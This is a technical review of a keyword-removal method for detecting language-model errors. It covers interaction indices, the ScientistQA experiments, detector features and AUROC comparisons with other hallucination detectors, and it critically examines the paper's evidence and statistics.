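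An interaction between two keywords may depend on a third. To allow for this, Tong and colleagues use the Banzhaf interaction index, which comes from the study of how groups of players share power. The index repeats the calculation for a pair with every possible combination of the other keywords already neutralised, and then takes the average. Let B be one of these combinations, or backgrounds, and let u<sub>B</sub>(S) be the further effect of neutralising S once B is already neutralised. For a question with q keywords, the formula is

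$$\bar{I}_{ij}=\frac{1}{2^{q-2}}\sum_{B}\Big(u_B(\{i,j\})-u_B(\{i\})-u_B(\{j\})\Big).$$

With six keywords, each pair has 16 backgrounds, all with equal weight.

Marichal and Mathonet (2010), in *Weighted Banzhaf power and interaction indexes through weighted approximations of games*, show that two voters can interact strongly even when their average interaction is zero. In a majority vote among three people, if the third does not vote in favour, both of the other votes are needed, which gives an interaction of +1. If the third votes in favour, either of the other votes is enough, and the interaction is −1. These two values average to zero. Requiring the original interaction and the average to agree therefore guards against a result that holds in only one background, but it also excludes real interactions that change with the background.

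The Harsanyi dividend isolates the part of an effect that belongs to one particular set of keywords. It takes the effect of neutralising the whole set and subtracts everything that smaller sets within it already explain:

$$H(S)=\sum_{T\subseteq S}(-1)^{|S|-|T|}u(T).$$

Here T runs over all subsets of S, and the vertical bars stand for the number of keywords in a set. Marichal and Mathonet give the same formula and call it the Möbius transform.

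Suppose the question about the award and the university also mentions a scientific society.

| Keywords neutralised | Effect u | Part due to this set alone H |
|---|---|---|
| Award | +0.5 | +0.5 |
| University | −0.4 | −0.4 |
| Society | +0.3 | +0.3 |
| Award and university | +0.2 | +0.1 |
| Award and society | +0.9 | +0.1 |
| University and society | −0.2 | −0.1 |
| All three | +0.3 | −0.2 |

A pair's dividend equals its original interaction, which is +0.1 for the award and the university. When the society is already neutralised, also neutralising the award has an effect of +0.6, neutralising the university has an effect of −0.5, and neutralising both has an effect of 0, so their interaction is 0 − 0.6 − (−0.5) = −0.1. The Banzhaf average of +0.1 and −0.1 is therefore zero.

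Tong and colleagues also calculate a higher-order share, the proportion of all interaction strength that comes from sets of three or more keywords. They ignore the signs of the interactions and leave out the dividends of single keywords. In this example, the share is 0.2 out of 0.5, or 40 per cent.

### Testing every combination

For the full experiment, Tong and colleagues again used Llama 3.1 8B Instruct and the probe-known questions from ScientistQA. They took up to six keywords from each question, counting negation words such as "not" and "never" as separate keywords. They chose negation words first, then attributes near them, then attributes that only one of the scientists had, and set this order before measuring any effects.

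The researchers neutralised every combination of keywords in each question, scoring up to 64 versions of it. Of 1,084 questions, they excluded 8 with an invalid name and 16 with fewer than two usable keywords. The remaining 1,060 questions, 449 with wrong answers and 611 with correct ones, contained 4,128 pairs of keywords.

The table gives the results at the .10 threshold. Tong and colleagues calculated each percentage within a question and then averaged over questions.

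| Measure | Wrong answers (%) | Correct answers (%) | 95% interval for the difference (points) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Competition | 19.3 | 13.7 | 2.3 to 8.7 |
| Redundancy | 9.2 | 9.5 | −2.8 to 2.3 |
| Synergy | 0.6 | 0.7 | −0.7 to 0.5 |
| Other | 70.9 | 76.1 | not given |
| Higher-order share | 29.9 | 28.5 | −1.1 to 3.9 |

Only competition clearly differed in frequency between wrong and correct answers, and it did so at both thresholds. At .05, it occurred in 26.6 per cent of pairs in wrong answers and 21.2 per cent in correct ones, a difference of 5.5 points when calculated from the unrounded figures (interval 1.6 to 9.0). At .20, the figures were 9.9 and 6.4 per cent (interval for the difference 1.2 to 5.9 points). These intervals may be somewhat too narrow because, unlike those in the single-keyword test, they treat questions about the same scientist as independent.

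The result fits the latent-key account, but many other accounts would predict it too. Every ScientistQA question contains evidence for the right answer. If a model uses that evidence at all and still answers wrongly, something else must have outweighed it, often another phrase in the question. The experiment doesn't show that pretraining frequency gives that phrase its influence.

The two keywords in a competing pair can come from the same clue. In the Einstein question, "never" and the name of the prize both belong to the clause that determines the answer, and they would count as a competing pair if the name favoured Einstein. Tong and colleagues don't report how many competing pairs include a negation word.

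The large "Other" group consists of keyword pairs that meet none of the three definitions. It can include strong effects of several kinds, so its size does not establish their interpretation that only a few pairs have strong effects. For example, it includes two phrases whose effects are +0.8 each and simply add up. It would still include them if they interacted strongly in the original question but the interaction averaged to zero over all backgrounds. In the invented figures for the Einstein question, "never" and the prize also belong to the group despite an interaction of +1.4, because both separate effects are negative.

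The higher-order share of 29 or 30 per cent, which Tong and colleagues call substantial, is weak evidence that three or more keywords combine systematically. The share would be fairly high even without any meaningful interactions, because each dividend combines the margins from many versions of a question, and small, unrelated disturbances in those margins accumulate, especially in larger sets. If every version of a three-keyword question had an independent disturbance of the same typical size, the higher-order share would be about a third. The questions in the experiment averaged about four keyword pairs, so most probably had about three keywords.

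Such interactions may also be unstable. *Evaluating and Explaining Prompt Sensitivity of LLMs Using Interactions* measured them in 50 open models on multiple-choice questions, making small changes to the surrounding format, such as replacing "Answers" with "ANSWERS". In one question about which animal does not lay eggs, the interaction between "lay" and "eggs" only changed from 0.62 to 0.61, but the interaction among "NOT", "lay", "eggs" and "dogs" fell from 0.52 to −0.06. Even when a model's answer stayed the same, 60 to 80 per cent of the important interactions reversed sign, more than doubled or fell by more than half.

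Interactions among a few words were the most stable, which gives some reason to trust the results for pairs. But Tong and colleagues used only one wording of each question, so a different layout might change some of their labels. The overall difference in competition should be more reliable than the label for any one pair, because it is an average over hundreds of questions.

### Neutralising both competing keywords

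The test of written answers on 91 wrongly answered questions also included versions with both competing keywords neutralised. Tong and colleagues had divided the scientists into two halves in advance and used only errors from one half. Of these errors, 92 had a pair of keywords with opposite effects larger than .10, and they dropped one because it had no suitable control.

The last column of the table divides the share of right names by the share of wrong ones.

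| Words neutralised | Right name (%) | Wrong name (%) | Odds of right against wrong |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | 37.9 | 60.9 | 0.62 |
| Keyword supporting the wrong answer | 52.4 | 44.7 | 1.17 |
| Keyword supporting the right answer | 15.4 | 83.5 | 0.18 |
| Both keywords | 25.9 | 70.5 | 0.37 |
| Unrelated words matched to the wrong-supporting keyword | 38.0 | 60.1 | 0.63 |
| Unrelated words matched to the right-supporting keyword | 32.5 | 65.9 | 0.49 |
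| Both sets of unrelated words | 27.7 | 70.4 | 0.39 |

Neutralising the keyword that supported the wrong answer produced the right name 14.4 percentage points more often than neutralising its matched control (interval 9.8 to 19.5). Neutralising both keywords gave worse answers than leaving the question unchanged. A correction therefore has to identify the misleading keyword and remove it while keeping the useful one.

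The two keywords affected the answer almost independently. Neutralising the wrong-supporting keyword multiplied the odds of a correct answer by 1.88, and neutralising the right-supporting one multiplied them by 0.30. If the effects were fully independent, neutralising both would give odds of 0.35, close to the measured 0.37. These odds come from averages, so strong interactions in individual questions could have cancelled out.

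Neutralising two unrelated stretches of text lowered the odds almost as much as neutralising both keywords. The separate effects of the unrelated stretches predict odds of 0.50, but the odds with both neutralised were 0.39. Part of the fall from neutralising both keywords may therefore come from general damage to the question. With less of the question to go on, the model may have reverted to the name it already favoured.

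The selection of questions limits how far these results apply. If the half of the questions that Tong and colleagues used contained about half of the 461 original errors, only around 40 per cent of those errors had a qualifying pair. In the wider set of questions, fewer than one pair in five competed even when the answer was wrong, and pairs also competed fairly often when the answer was correct.

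## Two rounds of removal as an error detector

An error detector has to work without access to the correct answer. Measuring how strongly an answer depends on a single phrase helps little, because right answers depend on single phrases as strongly as wrong ones do. Tong and colleagues therefore remove an influential phrase and check which answer the model then prefers.

### Recovery or a near tie

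If the answer is wrong, Tong and colleagues expect the most influential phrase to be misleading. Removing it should make the model switch to the other candidate, because the evidence for the right answer is still in the question. A second search should then find another phrase with a strong effect, because the answer now depends on that evidence.

If the answer is right, the most influential phrase should be part of the evidence. Once that phrase is removed, the remaining phrases fit both candidates, so the model should rate the two about equally, and none of the remaining phrases should have much effect.

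The questions about Higgs and Yamanaka illustrate the two outcomes. The table gives the detector's margin, which is the score of the model's own answer minus the rival answer's score. The signs for Yamanaka are therefore the reverse of those given earlier.

| Model's answer | Own-minus-rival margin before | Margin after | Effect of the phrase |
|---|---|---|---|
| Higgs (wrong) | +0.67 | −0.33 | +1.00 |
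| Yamanaka (right) | +1.63 | +0.01 | +1.62 |

Undoing the logarithm gives the ratio between the two names' typical probabilities per token. Higgs's probability was 1.95 times Hawking's before the removal, and Hawking's was 1.39 times Higgs's after it. Yamanaka's fell from 5.1 times his rival's to almost exactly the same. Removing the phrase reduced the margin more for Yamanaka, the right answer, so the final margin distinguishes the two cases better than the size of the drop. Tong and colleagues offer the cases as illustrations, not as evidence of the detector's accuracy.

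The near tie doesn't follow from the latent-key model alone. In the Clapton question, they expect removing "All-Stars" after a right answer to leave only the record label, which fits both musicians and so wouldn't distinguish between them. But they explain the original error by saying that the label favours Clapton even though it fits both.

In the earlier example with invented odds, suppose the label favours Clapton by only 2 to 1, so the model correctly picks Stewart with a probability of 57 per cent. Without the remark about the band, the label and the prior together favour Clapton by 3 to 1, and Stewart's probability falls to 25 per cent. If both names have two tokens, the own-minus-rival margin falls from +0.14 to −0.55. When the label favours Clapton by 5 to 1 and the model wrongly picks him, removing the label lowers the margin from +0.31 to −0.49. Both margins change from positive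 to negative, so the right answer would look like a wrong one that removal had corrected.

A near tie therefore requires the remaining phrases to balance. They can't always balance, since 13.7 per cent of keyword pairs competed even in questions the model answered correctly.

Models' confidence also doesn't reliably fall when evidence is removed. *Pathologies of Neural Models Make Interpretations Difficult* (2018) removed the least important words from inputs, one at a time, as long as the model's answer stayed the same. The inputs often became extremely short with little loss of confidence, and average confidence rose on questions about images. This is a reason for caution rather than a direct test of the prediction, because those models were much older and the removals spared the most important words.

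### A search through two-word spans

For their detector, Tong and colleagues don't look for awards or universities as they did when testing single keywords. They use a mechanical search:

1. They score the model's answer and a rival answer, and calculate the own-minus-rival margin.
2. They split the prompt from left to right into spans of two words, with a single word at the end if the number is odd.
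3. They neutralise each span in turn and measure how much the margin falls.
4. They keep the five largest effects, ignoring their signs.
5. They delete the span with the largest effect from the text.
6. They split the shortened prompt into new two-word spans and repeat steps 3 and 4.
7. They give the measurements from both rounds to a classifier, which estimates whether the original answer was right.

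In their overview of the method, the model answers again after the deletion. But in the version they tested, the model writes no new answer, and they keep scoring the original answer against the same rival.

The span boundaries don't depend on meaning. If the split began at the first word of the Clapton question, "Warner Bros." would be one span and "Records. However," another. The words "was not" would also form a span. Deleting them would leave a clause that links the musician to the All-Stars, and so would make Clapton the right answer. A large shift after this deletion would show that the model's answer depended on the negation, but it would not help identify a misleading label.

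The procedure also differs from the prediction because steps 4 and 5 ignore the sign of the effect. The prediction concerns a phrase that supports the model's answer, but the strongest span may support the rival. In the worked example, the label has an effect of +0.80 and the remark has an effect of −0.69. If the remark were slightly stronger, the search would delete the evidence for Stewart and the model would favour Clapton even more, so there would be no recovery even though the answer was wrong.

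### The 127 features

The classifier receives 127 numbers, or features, for each answer. Many describe hidden states, the lists of numbers that a layer of the network holds for each token. Tong and colleagues compress these long lists with principal component analysis, a method that keeps the directions in which the examples differ most.

| What the features describe | Number | Requires removal |
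|---|---|---|
| Scores of the two answers with the full prompt | 2 | No |
| Hidden states for the two answers with the full prompt | 16 | No |
| Average hidden state across the model's own answer | 48 | No |
| Changes in the scores in the first round | 30 | Yes |
| Changes in the hidden states in the first round | 16 | Yes |
| Scores in the second round, and differences between the rounds | 15 | Yes |

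Of the 127 features, 66 involve no removal and only 15 come from the second round. *Shaking to Reveal* (2025), an earlier detector, also used shifts in hidden states but produced them by adding noise to the prompt.

The classifier is a logistic regression, which multiplies each feature by a weight, adds up the results and converts the total into a probability. It learns the weights from answers already marked right or wrong, and it can use any consistent difference between the two groups, not just recoveries and near ties. A high AUROC therefore shows that some features are informative but doesn't confirm the prediction behind the method. Tong and colleagues don't report how many wrong answers recovered or how many right ones ended near a tie.

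### Where the rival answer comes from

In ScientistQA, the rival answer is the other scientist. For TriviaQA, a collection of trivia questions, Tong and colleagues paired each correct answer with a fixed wrong one and had the model choose between them. This differs from the usual TriviaQA task, in which the model answers without being given options.

DROP, a set of questions about supplied passages, doesn't come with alternative answers, so a language model wrote a rival for each answer without using the official answer. This keeps the official answers from leaking into the rivals, but the knowledge of the model that wrote them could still help the detector. A rival can be right only when the original answer is wrong, so if that model was good at the task, its rivals would tend to be right in exactly those cases. Tong and colleagues don't name the model or report how many of its rivals were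 correct.

A different risk with the TriviaQA pairs is that the wrong answers may differ in style from the right ones. *PARALLAX* (Hussain and Kantarcioglu, 2026) tested how much such differences matter, using a baseline that compares only the wording of answers, without access to the model. It reached an AUROC of .98 on HaluEval, a widely used set of right and wrong answers, and .69 on another set, TruthfulQA. On two sets where models had answered freely, it did no better than guessing. The baseline uses the reference answer, so it can help check a benchmark but is not a practical detector.

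Tong and colleagues report no text-only control of this kind. The danger is probably smaller on ScientistQA, where both candidates are names of real scientists, than on TriviaQA, where someone had to choose the wrong answers.

They tested a version with no rival, which has 87 features and measures only how much the score of the model's own answer falls when a span is neutralised. The table compares its AUROC with that of the full detector.

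| Model | ScientistQA: rival | ScientistQA: no rival | TriviaQA: rival | TriviaQA: no rival | DROP: rival | DROP: no rival |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Llama | .902 | .866 | .965 | .896 | .919 | .873 |
| Mistral | .822 | .736 | .964 | .943 | .968 | .956 |
| Qwen | .861 | .758 | .909 | .885 | .907 | .728 |

The loss ranges from .012 for Mistral to .179 for Qwen, both on DROP. Some loss is expected because, without a rival, a fall in the answer's score may come from general damage to the prompt, which a margin partly cancels out. The detector still performs well above guessing in every case, so it doesn't depend entirely on having a rival.

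### Accuracy on familiar kinds of question

The three models are the instruction-tuned versions of Llama 3.1 8B, Mistral 7B and Qwen2.5 7B. The figures below are AUROCs for the exhaustive search, which tests every span. For the last column, Tong and colleagues trained the detector on ScientistQA and applied it unchanged to questions about athletes, musicians and buildings.

| Model | ScientistQA, probe-known | ScientistQA, all | TriviaQA | DROP | New subjects |
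|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Llama | .910 | .794 | .949 | .919 | .931 |
| Mistral | .822 | .739 | .964 | .968 | .850 |
| Qwen | .861 | .720 | .909 | .907 | .848 |

On GSM8K, a set of arithmetic word problems, the scores were lower, at .744 to .760.

Using the detector also requires a cut-off for accepting an answer. With a cut-off of 0.5, Llama's detector classified answers to the probe-known questions with 82.5 per cent accuracy, the average of its accuracy on right answers and its accuracy on wrong ones.

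Scores were much lower on the full ScientistQA set than on the probe-known questions. Tong and colleagues expected this, because removing a misleading phrase can't bring back a fact the model never learned. But the gap only weakly supports their account, because the score of a detector that removes nothing also fell, from .730 to .646 for Llama. Errors caused by missing facts may be harder to detect on this task with any of these methods.

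Comparisons between the three models are also rough because each had its own set of probe-known questions (1,077 for Llama, 621 for Mistral and 1,204 for Qwen).

Sharma, Sayem and Ibrahim (2026), in *LLM Hallucination Detection via Low-rank Multilinear Decomposition*, point out a more general weakness of AUROC. The usual calculation compares answers to different questions, so a detector can score well by identifying difficult questions, even if it gives every answer to a question the same rating and so can't tell right answers from wrong ones. Sharma and colleagues therefore sample ten answers per question and also compare right and wrong answers to the same question. Tong and colleagues use one answer per question in their detector tests, so their scores may partly reflect question difficulty.

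### Keeping people separate

ScientistQA has several questions about some scientists. If a detector is trained on one question about Einstein and tested on another, it may do well because it has learned something about Einstein. To prevent this, Tong and colleagues divided the questions into five parts and put all questions about the same person in the same part. They trained on four parts, tested on the fifth, and repeated this until every part had been used for testing. They ran this procedure three times with different random divisions.

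They also measured the effect of dropping this precaution and assigning questions at random.

| Model | Probe-known: people separate | Probe-known: random | All questions: people separate | All questions: random |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Llama | .908 | .917 | .794 | .819 |
| Mistral | .824 | .846 | .739 | .789 |
| Qwen | .861 | .887 | .720 | .768 |

Random assignment raised the removal detector's scores by .009 to .050. The scores of a hidden-state detector without removal rose far more, from .765 to .904 for Llama on probe-known questions. This suggests that the removal detector depends less on recognising particular people, although the random version also used one test set at a time instead of five rotating parts, which could explain some of the change. Tong and colleagues write that they didn't complete this check for Mistral and Qwen, but their table has figures for both.

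One possible overlap remains. Every question names two scientists, and the paper doesn't explain whether the grouping separates both of them or only one.

Sharma and colleagues warn of the same problem with repeated answers, so they keep all the answers to a question in the same set. The released code of one earlier detector instead assigns answers to the training and test sets at random, so the detector can be trained on some answers to a question and tested on others.

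### New subjects and a new format

The test on athletes, musicians and buildings is stricter than separating people, because the detector was never trained on these kinds of entity. Tong and colleagues fixed every part of the detector before this test, including the compression of the hidden states.

| Model | Questions | Athletes | Musicians | Buildings |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Llama | 477 | .955 | .897 | .945 |
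| Mistral | 423 | .872 | .860 | .856 |
| Qwen | 350 | .837 | .724 | .911 |

For Llama and Mistral, the overall score was higher than on ScientistQA, the dataset used to train the detector. Tong and colleagues suspect that the new questions suit the method better because they involve famous people and buildings, which the models probably know more about. They didn't measure how often these names appear in the training text.

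The detector's ranking of answers carried over better than its cut-off. With the cut-off still at 0.5, its balanced accuracy (the average of its accuracy on right answers and its accuracy on wrong ones) fell from 82.5 to 79.1 per cent for Llama, from 73.9 to 67.9 for Mistral and from 77.8 to 67.1 for Qwen. A user would probably need some answers already marked right or wrong to choose a better cut-off for a new subject.

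The new questions also had the same format as the old ones. A bigger change was to train the detector on TriviaQA and test it on DROP. Its AUROC on DROP was .709 for Llama, .852 for Mistral and .705 for Qwen, compared with .919, .968 and .907 for detectors trained on DROP itself. Much of what the detector learns therefore seems specific to one kind of task.

### The cost of the search

The exhaustive search rescores the answers for every span in both rounds. Tong and colleagues developed two versions that need less computation because they first estimate which parts of the prompt matter and then test only the spans in those parts.

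One method uses attention. It divides the prompt into 12 blocks and keeps the six that receive the most attention when the model processes the candidate answers, giving extra weight to words whose attention differs between the two answers. The other uses gradients, which estimate how much the scores would change if each token were slightly neutralised. It ranks whole sentences and adds them until they cover 75 per cent of the estimated effect, but never tests more than 60 per cent of the spans.

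The table gives average costs per question for Llama on one Nvidia A100 processor.

| Search | Altered inputs | Seconds | Extra memory at peak (GiB) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Exhaustive | 74.2 | 2.65 | 0.96 |
| Attention | 39.5 | 1.68 | 0.84 |
| Gradient | 38.5 | 1.82 | 1.76 |

Screening by gradient tests slightly fewer inputs than screening by attention but takes longer, because calculating the gradients requires two extra backward passes through the network.

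The savings barely reduced accuracy for Llama. Its AUROC on probe-known questions fell from .910 to .906 with attention and .905 with gradients, and on new subjects it stayed within .009 of the exhaustive search. The other models lost more on new subjects, where Qwen's score fell from .848 to .761 with attention and .811 with gradients, and Mistral's fell from .850 to .803 and .809. The attention and gradient versions are therefore least reliable on new subjects, where a detector that needs no new training would be most useful.

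### How much of the score comes from removal

Tong and colleagues also tested detectors that lacked some of the features. The table combines several of their comparisons for probe-known ScientistQA and for the new subjects. A dash means they give no figure.

| Features | Llama | Mistral | Qwen | Llama, new subjects | Mistral, new subjects | Qwen, new subjects |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Margin alone | .653 | .525 | .586 | – | – | – |
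| Hidden states without removal | .894 | .807 | .762 | .854 | .695 | .627 |
| Hidden states and their shifts after removal | .910 | .825 | .853 | .896 | .832 | .829 |
| One round | .886 | .801 | .843 | – | – | – |
| Both rounds, random spans | .889 | .815 | .780 | .883 | .733 | .757 |
| Both rounds, strongest spans | .910 | .822 | .861 | .931 | .850 | .848 |

Comparing the first and last rows can't separate the value of removal from the value of the hidden states. Llama's score rises from .653 with the margin to .910 with the full detector, and Tong and colleagues credit gains of this size to the information from their interventions. But the full detector also uses hidden states that involve no removal, and for Llama those states alone reach .894.

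The second and third rows are a fairer comparison because they differ only in the shifts that removal causes. The gain on ScientistQA is .016 for Llama, .018 for Mistral and .091 for Qwen, an average of .042. The paper's table instead lists the average as .091, which is Qwen's gain alone, and the text lists it as .035.

Guessing gives an AUROC of .5. In this comparison, the hidden states without removal account for 96 per cent of the improvement over guessing for Llama, 94 per cent for Mistral and 74 per cent for Qwen. The remainder is only what removal adds to those states. A classifier given only the shifts reaches an AUROC of .783 for Llama, but most of the information in the shifts is already in the unaltered states.

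Removal helps much more on new subjects, where the gains are .042, .137 and .202, an average of .127. Without removal, Qwen's hidden states fall to .627, which accounts for only 39 per cent of the full detector's advantage over guessing. This fits an independent study, *Representation-based Broad Hallucination Detectors Fail to Generalize Out of Distribution* (2025), which tested hidden-state detectors across datasets and concluded that they tend to rely on cues specific to one task or dataset. The best evidence for removal is therefore that it helps a detector transfer to new subjects. The evidence that it improves accuracy on familiar questions is much weaker, at least for Llama and Mistral.

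Tong and colleagues don't report the same comparison for TriviaQA or DROP, where the detector had some of its highest scores. On TriviaQA, the shifts alone scored .755 for Llama, .628 for Mistral and .659 for Qwen, compared with .909 to .964 for the full detector. Most of the gap could come from changes in the answers' scores, which also require removal, or from hidden states that can be obtained without it.

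### Why hidden states do so well here

The .894 for hidden states without removal is surprisingly high for shortcut errors. Cheang, Chan and colleagues (2025), in *Do LLMs Really Know What They Don't Know?*, found that similar errors look much like correct answers inside a model. In one example, a model completes "Barack Obama was born in the city of" with "Chicago", a city it strongly associates with Obama.

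To identify association-driven errors, Cheang and colleagues blocked the model's attention to the subject's name and measured how much its predictions changed. They classed a wrong answer as association-driven if it depended on the name more than the average right answer did. Llama 3 8B made 1,406 association-driven errors and 7,381 others. Existing detectors reached AUROCs of only about .48 to .69 on the association-driven errors, compared with .86 to .93 on the rest. Cheang and colleagues conclude that hidden states mainly reflect whether a model is recalling something about the subject, rather than whether the answer is true.

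The two results may be compatible, because the ScientistQA detector also uses the hidden state for the rival answer. A detector that used only the state for the model's own answer reached .730 on probe-known questions, much closer to the range that Cheang and colleagues report. The classifiers differ in other ways, so this is only a partial explanation.

The classifier may instead have learned patterns in how the questions were written or in which ones the model finds hard. Its score of .854 on new subjects rules out simple memorisation of scientists, but not this explanation, because the new questions follow the same pattern. Testing a classifier given only the question text and the two names would help to show whether this explanation is right.

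### What the second round and the choice of spans add

In the paper's direct comparison, the second round raises the AUROC by .024 for Llama, .021 for Mistral and .018 for Qwen. Tong and colleagues give no confidence intervals for these gains, and differences this small could be partly due to chance.

The third row of the table casts more doubt on them. It contains nothing from the second round, because the shifts in hidden states all come from the first, yet it equals the full two-round detector for Llama and slightly exceeds it for Mistral. Only Qwen does better with the full detector, by .008.

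By the paper's description, the one-round detector should have all of the third row's features plus the first-round score changes. Yet it does worse than the third row in every model, and for Llama and Mistral it does worse than hidden states without any removal. If it lacked some of the hidden states, their absence explains part of its gap to the full detector. If it had them all, the first-round score changes must have made the classifier slightly worse. On these figures, the second round adds about .02 on ScientistQA at best, and perhaps almost nothing. The second round's value on the new subjects is unknown because there is no one-round result for them.

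The evidence for choosing spans carefully is stronger. Tong and colleagues repeated the procedure with random spans in place of the strongest ones. In matched runs on ScientistQA, the strongest spans outperformed random ones by .019 for Llama, .009 for Mistral and .081 for Qwen. On new subjects, the differences were .050, .110 and .096, respectively.

They also trained detectors on one kind of span and tested them on the other. Detectors trained on random spans still did better on new subjects when tested on the strongest spans. Scores rose from .883 to .920 for Llama, from .733 to .789 for Mistral and from .757 to .778 for Qwen. The strongest spans are therefore more informative regardless of which spans the detector was trained on.

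These results don't show that the strongest spans are misleading keywords. The paper calls them keywords, but they are the word pairs with the largest effects and may include evidence, negation or fragments of a name. The exhaustive search also measures every span before picking five, so its selection reflects the whole prompt, while five random spans sample only a small part of it. Comparing these spans with the awards and universities that Tong and colleagues matched to the scientists' profiles would test the importance of keywords more directly, but they didn't run the detector on those.

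## Which errors keyword removal can and cannot identify

Removing a misleading phrase can restore the right answer only if the model can produce that answer without it. Many wrong answers have other causes. Tong and colleagues sort them into four kinds, according to which part of the latent-key model fails.

### Four kinds of error

In the latent-key model, a correct answer requires the right key to have enough weight and then to produce the right name. The table applies this to the Clapton question, with invented numbers and the assumption that the wrong key always produces "Clapton".

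| Kind of error | What fails | Weight of the right key | Chance that this key produces "Stewart" | Overall chance of "Stewart" |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Missing knowledge | The right key leads to no clear answer | 90% | 50% | 45% |
| Wrong knowledge | The right key leads to a wrong answer | 90% | 5% | 4.5% |
| Distraction by context | The wrong key outweighs the right one | 10% | 100% | 10% |
| Unstable inference | The keys have about equal weight | 50% | 100% | 50% |

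A model with missing knowledge or unstable inference gives a mixture of names when asked the same question repeatedly, while one with wrong knowledge or a distraction gives "Clapton" nearly every time. Repeated answers alone can't distinguish between the two possible causes of each pattern, so Tong and colleagues test the model's knowledge separately.

They expect keyword removal to work best on errors caused by distraction. For missing knowledge and unstable inference, they recommend looking for disagreement between answers or for signs of these errors in the model's hidden states. A model that has learned something false can give the same wrong answer confidently and consistently, so they recommend checking such answers against outside evidence.

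### How the sorting works

Tong and colleagues start with questions the model answered wrongly, then have it answer each original prompt six more times with some randomness. For ScientistQA and TriviaQA, they also use a knowledge probe that gives a score between 0 and 1.

| Probe score | Wrong answers out of six | Label |
|---|---|---|
| Below .25 | Any number | Wrong knowledge |
| .25 to .75 | Any number | Missing knowledge |
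| Above .75 | 5 or 6 | Distraction |
| Above .75 | 2 to 4 | Unstable inference |
| Above .75 | 0 or 1 | Unclassified |

On ScientistQA, the probe asks whether a deciding fact is true of each scientist. If o<sub>g</sub> is the odds of "yes" for the scientist whom the fact fits, and o<sub>d</sub> the odds of "yes" for the other, the score is

$$p=\frac{o_g}{o_g+o_d}.$$

If a question has several deciding facts, the score is the average over them.

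Suppose the model wrongly picks Einstein over Witten. Asked whether each man won the Nobel Prize in Physics, it gives "yes" a probability of 95 per cent for Einstein and 60 per cent for Witten. The odds are 19 for Einstein and 1.5 for Witten, so the score is 19 / (19 + 1.5), or .93, and the model counts as knowing the fact. The error is then a distraction if the model picks Einstein in five of the six repeated answers, and unstable inference if it picks him in three.

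This score accounts for a model's tendency to say "yes" to everything, but it can give a different result from the yes-or-no test behind the probe-known questions. In the example, the model would fail that test because it leans towards "yes" for Witten. A model with probabilities of 60 and 40 per cent would pass the test but score only .69 here, which counts as missing knowledge. This may be why 66 of 453 errors on probe-known questions are labelled as missing knowledge.

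Chance also affects whether an error is classified as distraction or unstable inference. In the earlier worked example, the model has the facts it needs but gives the wrong answer, Clapton, a probability of 65 per cent. This is distraction by definition, because the wrong key outweighs the right one. But six answers drawn with that probability would include five or six wrong ones only 32 per cent of the time, and two to four wrong ones 66 per cent of the time. The sorting would therefore usually label this standard example of a shortcut as unstable inference.

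### Shares that are hard to compare

The table gives the percentage of Llama's errors with each label.

| Label | ScientistQA, all | ScientistQA, probe-known | TriviaQA | GSM8K | DROP |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Wrong knowledge | 5.4 | 0.0 | 47.6 | 7.2 | 8.6 |
| Missing knowledge | 43.0 | 14.6 | 37.4 | 21.0 | 24.0 |
| Distraction | 34.7 | 57.0 | 11.2 | 47.1 | 57.0 |
| Unstable inference | 15.3 | 26.0 | 2.4 | 20.0 | 9.8 |
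| Unclassified | 1.7 | 2.4 | 1.4 | 4.7 | 0.6 |

Tong and colleagues warn against comparing these shares across benchmarks, because each benchmark has its own probe. For TriviaQA, they calculate the score from the log-likelihoods of the right and wrong answers to the question alone. For GSM8K and DROP, the model answers a probe six times and must get at least four right on GSM8K and five on DROP. If it fails, they classify the failure as wrong knowledge when it gives the same wrong answer at least five times, and as missing knowledge otherwise.

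The GSM8K probe removes the story from a word problem and gives the model the calculations from the official solution with their results left blank. A model that can add and multiply but can't work out which calculations the story requires would pass. If it kept failing the full problem, its error would count as a distraction, even if no phrase had misled it. The DROP probe has a similar problem because it supplies only one or two sentences of the passage. A model that can't find the relevant sentences in a long passage would also appear distracted.

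The two ScientistQA columns are easier to compare because they use the same probe. As expected, limiting the set to probe-known questions lowers the share of errors attributed to missing knowledge from 43 to 15 per cent and raises the share attributed to distraction from 35 to 57 per cent.

### What each detector can observe

SelfCheckGPT compares a response with other responses to the same prompt and treats contradictions as a warning. Semantic entropy groups answers that mean the same thing and measures how widely they are spread. If p(c) is the share of answers with meaning c, the entropy is

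$$H=-\sum_c p(c)\log p(c).$$

The entropy of a model's answers is zero when they all agree. If a model outputs "Clapton" 65 per cent of the time and "Stewart" 35 per cent, the entropy is 0.65, and swapping the two shares doesn't change it. Entropy therefore can't show which name is right, which is a serious limitation when there are only two candidates.

Hidden-state detectors, such as SAPLMA, learn from labelled answers which internal states tend to accompany errors. MiniCheck, a fact-checking model, estimates how well a reference text supports a statement. Tong and colleagues used MiniCheck to check the language model's answer alone and, in what they call the contrastive version, to compare the support for both candidate answers.

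The table gives AUROCs for Llama.

| Detector | ScientistQA, probe-known | ScientistQA, all | TriviaQA | GSM8K | DROP |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Removal, exhaustive search | .910 | .794 | .949 | .747 | .919 |
| Hidden states, middle-layer probe | .730 | .646 | .873 | .806 | .826 |
| Hidden states, SAPLMA | .671 | .657 | .840 | .719 | .869 |
| SelfCheckGPT | .593 | .580 | .747 | .790 | .765 |
| Semantic entropy | .518 | .528 | .708 | .503 | .752 |
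| MiniCheck, one answer | .717 | .809 | .658 | .558 | .604 |
| MiniCheck, contrastive | .926 | .987 | .823 | .506 | .526 |

On ScientistQA, MiniCheck had both scientists' full profiles, which contain the deciding facts. Its score of .926 on probe-known questions mostly shows that a good fact-checker can look up the answer. Tong and colleagues accept that direct checking is better when reliable evidence is available, and recommend keyword removal when it isn't.

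The removal detector (.910) outscores semantic entropy (.518) partly because it uses marked answers and a rival candidate, while semantic entropy and SelfCheckGPT use neither. A fairer baseline is the hidden states of both candidates without keyword removal, which reached .894 in the earlier tests.

In theory, semantic entropy should do best where two of the four kinds of error, missing knowledge and unstable inference, are common. Together they make up 58 per cent of errors on the full ScientistQA set, where semantic entropy scores .528, and 34 per cent on DROP, where it scores .752. This is the opposite of the expected order, though the shares are only roughly comparable. Reporting each detector's AUROC for each kind of error would test the prediction directly, but Tong and colleagues don't do this.

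### Why arithmetic is harder

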